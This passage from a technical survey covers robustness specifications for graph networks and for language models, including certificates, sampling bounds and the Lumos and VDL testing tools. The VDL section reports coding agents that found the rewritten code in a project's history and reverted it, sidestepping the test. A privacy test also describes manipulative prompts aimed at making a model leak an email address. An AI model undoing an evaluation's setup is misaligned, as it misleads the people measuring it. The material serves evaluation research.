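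For each new node, they added edges to nodes of the other class and checked whether the oracle's answer changed. The last five columns give the share of nodes for which the answer changed. "Degree" means they added as many edges as the node already had.

| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, with edges | 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges | Degree | Degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
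| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 58.5% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

These figures count nodes, not permitted graphs. A set with a budget of three also contains graphs in which all the new edges lead to the node's own class, and these only strengthen the original answer. But a certificate has to hold for every graph in the set, so at K = 1, a certificate for three edge changes would guarantee a wrong answer on at least one permitted graph for almost half of the nodes that the network had classified correctly.

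### Three links are enough

A calculation for paper 1 shows why so few edges suffice. Let genetics and astronomy be the two classes, with equal numbers of papers. Under the probabilities above, each link to a genetics paper multiplies the odds in favour of genetics by

(0.0063 × 0.9985) / (0.0015 × 0.9937) ≈ 4.22

and each link to an astronomy paper divides them by the same number. At K = 1, features that are exactly average for genetics give odds of about 1.65 to 1.

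| Links of paper 1 | Odds for genetics | More likely field |
|---|---|---|
| 2 genetics | 29.4 to 1 | genetics |
| 2 genetics, 1 astronomy | 7.0 to 1 | genetics |
| 2 genetics, 2 astronomy | 1.65 to 1 | genetics |
| 2 genetics, 3 astronomy | 0.39 to 1 | astronomy |

After three additions, the probability of astronomy is 72%. Removing a genetics link has the same effect as adding an astronomy link, so an attacker could also remove both genetics links and add one astronomy link. With a budget equal to the degree, the attacker can at most balance the links, and the features determine the class. With two more changes, the links usually outweigh the features, which is why the share in the table rises from 55.4% to 99.4%.

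Stricter rules about the shape of the graph don't solve this problem. Some researchers also require the degree distribution to stay the same. An attacker can satisfy this rule by replacing a link between two genetics papers and a link between two astronomy papers with two links between the fields. Each paper keeps the same number of links, but those links are now weaker evidence of its field. When Gosch and colleagues imposed such a rule in a second graph model, their results hardly changed.

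### Networks that should have switched

Gosch and colleagues call a network over-robust if it keeps its answer after the oracle's answer has changed. If a network still assigned paper 1 to genetics after four astronomy links were added, only its resistance to the first two would be desirable.

They measured the share of each network's apparent robustness that was undesirable, with a budget equal to the node's degree. For a graph convolutional network, a common type, this share was 30.3% at K = 0.5 under an attack that linked each node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Stronger attacks, which search for the network's weaknesses, gave shares of 11.4% and 7.6%. They change the network's answer after fewer edge changes, often while the original answer is still right, so less of the measured robustness lies beyond the point where that answer becomes wrong. The same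 network is therefore too sensitive to some edge changes and not sensitive enough to others.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the oracle is given the classes of the existing nodes, while a standard graph network receives only their features and edges. At K = 0.5, the features alone identify the class at most 59.0% of the time, so they give the network little information about a new neighbour's class. The network's accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 90.3% for the oracle. When Gosch and colleagues combined the network with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, accuracy rose to 86.1%. The over-robust share fell from 30.3% to 20.9%, which suggests that missing information caused part of the over-robustness.

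They also prove that a specification limited to graphs whose right answer is unchanged need not reduce a model's accuracy. The best possible classifier meets this specification because it changes its answer exactly when the oracle does.

### Do the results carry over to real graphs?

Most nodes in real citation networks also have few links, which makes similar results plausible. On Cora-ML, a graph convolutional network typically kept its prediction for a paper with one link even after the paper gained more than ten links to papers on one other topic. Adding label propagation made the network much less stable but barely changed its accuracy (86.7% instead of 87.1%). Gosch and colleagues interpret this as a sign of over-robustness, but they call it a conjecture because nobody knows the process that generates real citations. Ignoring ten links can be justified when a paper's abstract is informative,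 as the row for K = 5 suggests.

The right answer after an attack is also debatable. In the synthetic graphs, it is the class that the evidence favours. But a genetics paper is still about genetics after someone inserts three false citations into the database, and a fraudulent account is still fraudulent after it befriends three honest users. If the attacker's edges are fake, every graph in the budget set has the same true answer, so the set is not over-inclusive.

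However, the network receives the same graph whether the links are fake or genuine. A network that still classifies a paper as "genetics" despite three fake astronomy links must also give that answer for a paper with the same words and five genuine links, even though most such papers are about astronomy. An edge budget therefore makes more sense for detecting fraud, where many links may be fake, than for sorting papers, where few are.

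### Molecules

In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges, and the model usually predicts one property of the whole graph. Changing the graph produces a different substance with its own correct prediction. Replacing the oxygen atom in water with sulfur gives hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas. Removing one oxygen atom from carbon dioxide gives carbon monoxide. For a model that predicts toxicity, even a budget of one atom is too large. Many graphs within an edge budget match no stable molecule, because a carbon atom normally forms only four bonds. The set of allowed graphs therefore also needs validity rules like those for loan records.

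Bojchevski and colleagues applied their smoothing method to MUTAG, a collection of 188 compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. They certified a large share of the compounds against added and removed bonds, and reported similar results for changes to the node features. They did not check whether the altered compounds would have the same effect on bacteria as the originals.

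The noise in this experiment makes the result hard to interpret chemically. The program deleted each bond with a probability of 40% and added one between each unbonded pair of atoms with a probability of 20%. A molecule with 20 atoms and 20 bonds has 170 unbonded pairs, so a noisy copy contains, on average, 12 of the original bonds and 34 added ones. A network that still classifies such copies correctly is probably relying on which atoms are present and how many there are. If so, it is easy to certify against bond changes for the same reason as a network that ignores edges.

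### Renumbered nodes

Renumbering the nodes of a graph never affects its meaning. A computer numbers the nodes to store them, but the numbers are arbitrary. In a water molecule, the bonds are 1–2 and 1–3 if the oxygen atom is number 1, but 1–2 and 2–3 if it is number 2. Switching between these numberings removes one bond from the stored table and adds another, which counts as two edge changes, so a budget of one edge change excludes an identical molecule.

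Let A be the table of edges, X the list of node features, and P any reordering of the nodes. The specification for a property of the whole graph is

f(PAPᵀ, PX) = f(A, X) for every P

where PAPᵀ is the table with its rows and columns in the new order. A molecule of 20 atoms has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, numberings. For node classification, the answers must move with their nodes.

The standard design of graph networks guarantees that renumbering the nodes does not change the prediction, so no certificate is needed. Each layer calculates a node's new vector from its old vector and the sum, maximum or mean of its neighbours' vectors. None of these depends on the order of the neighbours, and the layer uses the same weights for every node, so renumbering changes the order of the vectors but not their values. If the last step adds up all the vectors, the total is the same for every numbering, whatever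 the weights. Rounding can change the last digits, but this matters only in a near tie. A language model that reads the same graph as a written list of edges has no such guarantee.

The design also forces the same answer for some graphs that are different. For example, six carbon atoms can form one ring or two separate rings of three. In both graphs, every carbon atom has two carbon neighbours. If all the atoms start with the same vector, they still have identical vectors after every layer, and the totals for the two graphs are equal. A network of this kind therefore gives both graphs the same answer, which must be wrong for at least one of them whenever their correct answers differ.

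## Probability distributions over prompts and program variants

A certificate for an edge budget covers every permitted graph, and a single graph on which the answer changes refutes the specification. Bound propagation can't deliver such proofs for the large language models behind chatbots and programming assistants. They are far too big for it, and their makers often keep the weights secret. A weaker kind of specification needs only the model's answers. In place of a perturbation set it has a probability distribution D, which fixes how likely each variant is, and it requires that

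P( f(x′) meets the postcondition ) ≥ q, for x′ drawn from D

With q = 0.99, the specification allows the model to fail on variants that together account for up to 1% of the probability. D can be a distribution over variants of one input or over prompts generated from scratch. Prompts generated from scratch have no original answer to preserve, so the postcondition usually requires the answer to be correct or harmless.

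Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but it takes a vote over the model's outputs on them, and its certificate covers every input within a certain number of edits. When a specification uses a probability distribution over variants, each sample tests the model itself, and the result covers only the share of variants that pass.

### A hundred successes in a row

To check the specification, a tester draws n variants independently from D, runs the model on each and counts the successes, k. The share k/n estimates the true probability p. Testers usually allow for sampling error with an interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. At 95% confidence, the interval runs from the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5% to the value at which k or fewer would have that probability.

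Suppose that all of 100 variants succeed. The chance of this is p¹⁰⁰, so the lower limit is the solution of

p¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.964

The upper limit is 1. With one failure in the 100 runs, the lower limit drops to about 0.946.

The lower limit does not depend on the number of possible variants, so a hundred successes give the same limit for a set of 1,000 variants as for the 10³¹ versions of a typical film review. The method therefore takes little computation, but if those 10³¹ versions are equally likely, a hundred successes are compatible with failure on 3.6 × 10²⁹ of them. Raising the limit to 0.999 takes about 3,700 successes without a failure, and the limit stays below 1 however many variants are drawn.

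### Prompts built from a graph

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such distributions. A Lumos program randomly draws a few connected nodes from a graph and inserts their labels into a prompt template. One example uses a medical graph with more than 100,000 nodes, in which edges link drugs to the diseases they treat and to those for which they are contraindicated (patients with the disease should avoid the drug). The program draws a drug, then one disease of each kind. If it draws metoprolol, hypertension and asthma, the resulting question is which drug treats hypertension and is contraindicated for asthma.

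The graph also supplies the right answer, so nobody has to judge each question separately. Several drugs may be correct, so the program looks them all up to avoid offering one of them as a wrong option.

The next program, slightly simplified, tests a model that answers questions about pictures from a car's camera:

```
estimateProb 0.05 200 "Clopper-Pearson":
    obstacle := sample(meas({barrier, empty road}))
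    scene    := car + obstacle + heavy rain
    picture  := tool-call(simulator, scene)
    reply    := model(picture + "Must the car stop here?")
    answer   := "yes" if obstacle = barrier, else "no"
    toEstimate(reply agrees with answer)
```

The first line specifies 200 runs and an interval with a 5% error rate. The function `meas` assigns a weight to each option, and `sample` picks one according to the weights. A driving simulator then turns the description into a picture, and the last line records whether the model was right.

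The interval is valid only if the runs are independent and follow the same distribution, so every run must start from the same state. If a second language model judges the replies, it needs a new session for each run, and no tool may reuse a stored result from an earlier run.

### Right turns in the rain

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two small open models, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on three driving questions in two kinds of weather. The table gives the 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

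| Question | Llava, clear | Llava, rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the car stop? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

In the rain, Qwen2-VL answered only 6% of the 200 right-turn questions correctly, so its true accuracy is at most about 10%. The road is always clear in this test and the right answer is always "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. This makes it hard to accept Chaudhary and colleagues' description of the other answers as unsafe. In the failure they print, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor. That is overcautious, and it may also reflect the question's wording, since a turn can be possible without being advisable.

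The braking question is closer to a test of safety, because the right answer depends on whether there is a barrier. In one case, Llava answered that the road was clear when shown a barrier. But the percentages combine missed barriers with needless stops. A user could measure missed barriers, the dangerous error, separately just by removing "empty road" from the options in the program.

Language models usually choose their words at random, so a specification also has to fix how the model produces its answer. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether manipulative instructions could make Qwen-3, a model with 4 billion parameters, reveal a private email address. When they took one answer per prompt with the default settings, the interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 94% to 99%. They then used Beaver, a tool that bounds this probability over all the answers a model could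 give to a prompt, and the bounds averaged 52% and 76%. The upper bound implies a leak at least 24% of the time. Beaver also counts answers that the default settings rarely or never produce, so its bounds include leaks that might appear only under other settings, while the first interval describes the product as people use it.

### A language for program variants

In August 2026, Mahmud and colleagues introduced VDL, a language for describing distributions over rewritten software projects. They use it to test agents that are given a project and a bug report and have to repair the bug. Each agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model search files, edit code and run tests.

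A VDL program can draw n members of a set with `choose(n, X)` or a number between two limits with `unif(a, b)`. It can store values, branch with `if`, and repeat steps with `for` over a finite set. Only the `rewrite` instruction changes the project, by applying one of 14 transformations at chosen places in a source file. A3T's rule language, by comparison, limits how often each rule can apply but does not set the probability of each variant.

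Nine of the transformations restructure existing code, for example by swapping the branches of an `if`, renaming a local variable or splitting a string literal in two. The other five add code that has no effect. Two of these put a method name or phrase from the bug report in the added code as a decoy, so an agent that searches for those words finds the decoy as well.

Mahmud and colleagues prove that every variant poses the same task as the original project, meaning that it behaves identically and the same tests decide whether a repair succeeds. This holds after any number of steps because `rewrite` never touches the test files, each transformation preserves behaviour, and equivalence is transitive. A user can therefore write a new distribution without proving anything about it. However, the proof assumes that all 14 transformations are correct, and the one that swaps the two sides of a comparison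 can fail to preserve behaviour when evaluating them has side effects.

### Hazards in a large project

In a short function, a programmer can see everything on which a rewrite depends. In a project of several hundred files, a definition far from the rewritten line can make the rewrite unsafe. One transformation replaces a `for` loop with a `while` loop that fetches each item with Python's built-in function `next`. Suppose the file contains this function for turning pages:

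```python
def next(page):
    return page + 1
```

The rewritten loop would call this function instead of the built-in one and stop with an error. VDL therefore skips any loop where the code redefines a name that the new version needs. The transformation also has to add parentheses when it rewrites a loop such as `for x in a, b`, which goes through two items, because `iter(a, b)` calls `a` repeatedly until it returns `b`.

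Python programs seldom declare types, which makes it hard to tell whether swapping the operands of `a + b` would change the result. The `+` operator can join text, where order matters, or have a meaning defined by the project, so VDL leaves `a + b` unchanged unless it can infer the types.

Programs that inspect themselves are the hardest case. The following code builds a menu from the names of a class's methods:

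```python
class Commands:
    def start(self): ...
    def stop(self): ...

menu = [n for n in dir(Commands) if not n.startswith("_")]
```

If a transformation adds a method called `export` that does nothing, the menu gains a third entry. VDL adds no methods to classes that control their own list of attributes, or that inherit from certain frameworks known to do so. But the conditions Mahmud and colleagues list all concern the class itself and what it inherits from. `Commands` is an ordinary class that other code inspects, so the conditions would not exclude it.

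Rare faults matter because a variant can involve thousands of rewrites. If each rewrite independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing a fault, a variant with 3,000 rewrites would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. The roughly 43,000 differential tests from SymPy, sqlfluff and xarray revealed no faults, but each run applied only one transformation. For combinations of transformations, Mahmud and colleagues relied on the proof and on running the relevant tests for each bug before giving a variant to an agent.

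### Agents on rewritten projects

The experiment used a single distribution, which this outline summarizes:

```
rules ~ choose(3, all 14 transformations)
for rule in rules do
    p ~ unif(0, 1)
    files := files that the known repair changes
             + each other source file with probability p
    for file in files do
        rewrite 70% of the places where rule applies
```

The two decoy transformations also inserted each phrase into at most ten files. Without this limit, agents often noticed something was odd and restored the original code from the project's history.

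Mahmud and colleagues chose 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software problems with tests. They paired two scaffolds, the simple mini-SWE agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, with each of four models: Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Each combination attempted each task 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs. The table gives averages over the four models.

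| Scaffold | Tasks | Solved, original code | Drop on variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | Verified | 89.05% | 1.25 points |
| mini-SWE agent | Pro | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| OpenCode | Verified | 81.20% | 1.65 points |
| OpenCode | Pro | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

Two scaffolds, four models and two task collections gave 16 configurations. The success rate fell in 13 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in six. The largest drop, 6.7 points, was for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on the Pro tasks. On the Verified tasks, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent but 5.2 with OpenCode, so a ranking of models by robustness with one scaffold may not hold with the other. Among solved Verified tasks, the variants also cost more in all eight configurations, by up to 23%.

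Some of the agents' mistakes closely match the transformations. Opus searched a project for a phrase from the bug report and was misled by decoys that contained it. Kimi saw a test fail, wrongly blamed a piece of quoted text that VDL had split in two, and submitted its faulty repair unchanged. In another run, MiniMax found the rewrites in the project's history and undid them all, so it was effectively working on the original code. Such runs make the measured effect smaller.

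A lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model reads code superficially. The variants have the same correct repairs as the originals, but their decoys and pointless conditions would slow down a human programmer too. The experiment has no human comparison. Mahmud and colleagues describe a milder distribution, limited to six transformations that resemble ordinary tidying, but have not tested it. A drop on those variants would be better evidence of a weakness in the models.

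### How firm is a drop of 6.7 points?

Running each variant once is the best use of a fixed number of runs for estimating an average, even though an agent can fail a single run by bad luck. Suppose an agent always solves half of the variants and never solves the other half. Running twenty variants once each gives an estimate with a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 25 points for running four variants five times each, because repeated runs on the same variant add no new information.

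But this design cannot distinguish that agent from one that solves every variant half of the time, because both would succeed in about 10 of 20 runs. Only the first agent has variants on which it always fails, which an attacker could exploit repeatedly.

The average itself is also uncertain. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any number of runs, gives a margin of error for the average drop of

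√( ln(1/δ) / (N × T) )

where δ is the permitted error rate, N the number of runs per condition and T the number of tasks. For δ = 0.05, N = 20 and T = 26, the margin is 7.6 points, more than the largest drop. By this standard, Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't establish a drop in any configuration. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 288 runs per condition instead of 20. Their six significant results rest on bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed runs. These are much narrower but only approximate, and may be somewhat too narrow with 20 runs.

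Rewriting still probably has an effect. Thirteen of the 16 configurations showed a drop and six were significant; if rewriting made no difference, about eight would show a drop and about one would be significant. The size of the effect and the tasks it affects are less certain. Three of the 26 tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop, which would be around 2.5 points without them. One of the three comes from Element, a chat program written mainly in TypeScript. VDL rewrites only Python, so it can have changed little of the code that the agent had to repair, and part of the drop on that task may be chance. Of the 432 single-task comparisons, 14 were significant, which is no more than chance alone could produce at a 5% error rate.

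### The worst of several variants

An older score is stricter about individual failures. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested models that write Python functions from a description. They used more than 30 transformations of the description, the function's name, the layout and any code already present. For each transformation, they made s random variants of a prompt and counted the model as robust on that prompt only if it wrote a correct program for all s. Correct programs can be written in many ways, so they ran the programs on tests instead of comparing their text.

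A model may get several attempts. Let it write n programs for each variant, and let c be the number of attempts that succeed on all s variants. (The first attempts on each variant count together, then the second attempts, and so on.) The score for k attempts is the average over prompts of

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts is among the c. With k = 1 it is simply c/n.

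One model wrote a correct function to test whether all the numbers in a list were different. After the description was machine-translated into another language and back, the model wrote `!=` instead of `==`, so its function gave the opposite answer. Another model completed a function correctly when it was named `remove_lowercase` but not when it was named `removeLowercase`. Both models are small by current standards.

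Unlike an average, the score distinguishes a model that always fails on certain prompts from one that fails at random on some variants. Suppose a model's average success rate is 95%. If it always solves 95% of the prompts and never solves the rest, its score is 95% for every s. If it has an independent 5% chance of failing on each variant, its score is 77% for s = 5 and 60% for s = 10. Because the score can depend on s, scores computed with different numbers of variants aren't comparable. The score is also far from a true worst case, because five random variants have a 95% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of variants.

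Faulty variants do more harm here than in an average, as they do with reworded questions. Human annotators judged that over 90% of the altered prompts kept their meaning. One prompt probably didn't, because its request for the words in a "string" was changed to the words in a "chain", which is not a synonym in programming.

### Distance to the first failure

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure how far a prompt can change before the model fails. For a prompt t, their first quantity is the distance to the nearest failure:

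Δ(t) = the smallest ‖x − t‖ over all variants x on which the model fails

The second, ∇(t), is the distance to the farthest variant that the model handles correctly along with every closer one. The two quantities are equal for pictures, but they can differ for texts because there are gaps between the distances at which text variants lie. If the variants lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 and the model fails only on the last, then ∇ is 2 and Δ is 4. The final scores average both quantities over many prompts, so D here is a distribution over tasks, and the search around each task looks for the nearest failure.

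Paul and colleagues use a program that replaces words in a prompt with their nearest neighbours among the GloVe word vectors. It sorts the modified prompts by distance and tests them in order until the model generates a Java program that behaves differently from the one for the original prompt. This takes fewer than 17 runs per task on average. From tests on 900 tasks and four old models, including Gemini Pro 1.0 and Codex, they conclude that a model typically fails after two or three words are replaced.

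That number depends on the measure of distance. When the variants were sorted by the number of changed words, the first failure came after an average of only 1.1 to 1.4 replacements. The search is also incomplete, so the nearest failure may be closer than the one it found. Replacing up to five words of a 17-word description, with five candidates for each, gives about 21 million variants, but the program generated an average of 236 per task.

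Many of these failures may not be errors. One task is to replace a specified character with another. Its variants ask the model to replace a "protagonist", or to "publish" a Java program instead of writing one. Paul and colleagues keep such sentences on purpose, because users also choose wrong words. But a programmer would have to guess what replacing a "protagonist" meant, so a different program is a reasonable response. The measure therefore partly reflects how soon substitutions based on word vectors make the description lose its meaning.

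### Who chooses the distribution, and what about the worst input?

Chaudhary and colleagues defend statistical specifications on the grounds that no stronger guarantee is attainable for systems in real use. They point out that attacks find isolated failures in every large language model. They consider such failures inevitable among so many possible prompts, so a specification that forbids them all would always be false. They add that methods that analyse a network's internals can't handle models of this size, lose precision, and need access to weights that companies don't release.

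The objection is that a high success rate doesn't show how the model does on its worst input. This may not matter much for accidental variation. If 0.1% of harmless rephrasings confuse a medical chatbot, its operator can weigh that rate against other sources of error. But an attacker can keep trying. If the model fails on 0.1% of the distribution, 1,000 independent draws have a 63% chance of turning up at least one failure, and the attacker can then reuse the prompt that worked. A guided search would usually need fewer attempts. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the chosen distribution, not for the worst equivalent variant or for the code that agents meet in practice. They present their average drop as a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve.

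Whoever writes the distribution also influences the result. In the braking test, a model that always answered "no" would score 25% if three quarters of the scenes contained a barrier, and 75% if only one quarter did. Both figures are correct, but a company could choose the distribution that gives the higher one. Lumos and VDL don't prevent this, but they let anyone read the weights in the program, change them and rerun the test. Reporting results separately for barriers and empty roads would remove the dependence on this particular weight.

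Guarantees stronger than those from sampling are possible in some cases. Randomized smoothing with deleted words also works without access to a model's internals, and it certifies every text within a certain number of edits, though only for a version of the model that votes over copies of the text with words deleted. If a perturbation set has a few thousand members, such as the orderings of a small table, a tester can run a model of any size on all of them. If a program can convert all the variants to one standard form, as with different encodings of "é", the model receives the same input each time. None of these methods covers all the ways to rewrite a large software project, so sampling remains the practical choice for agents like those in the VDL experiment.
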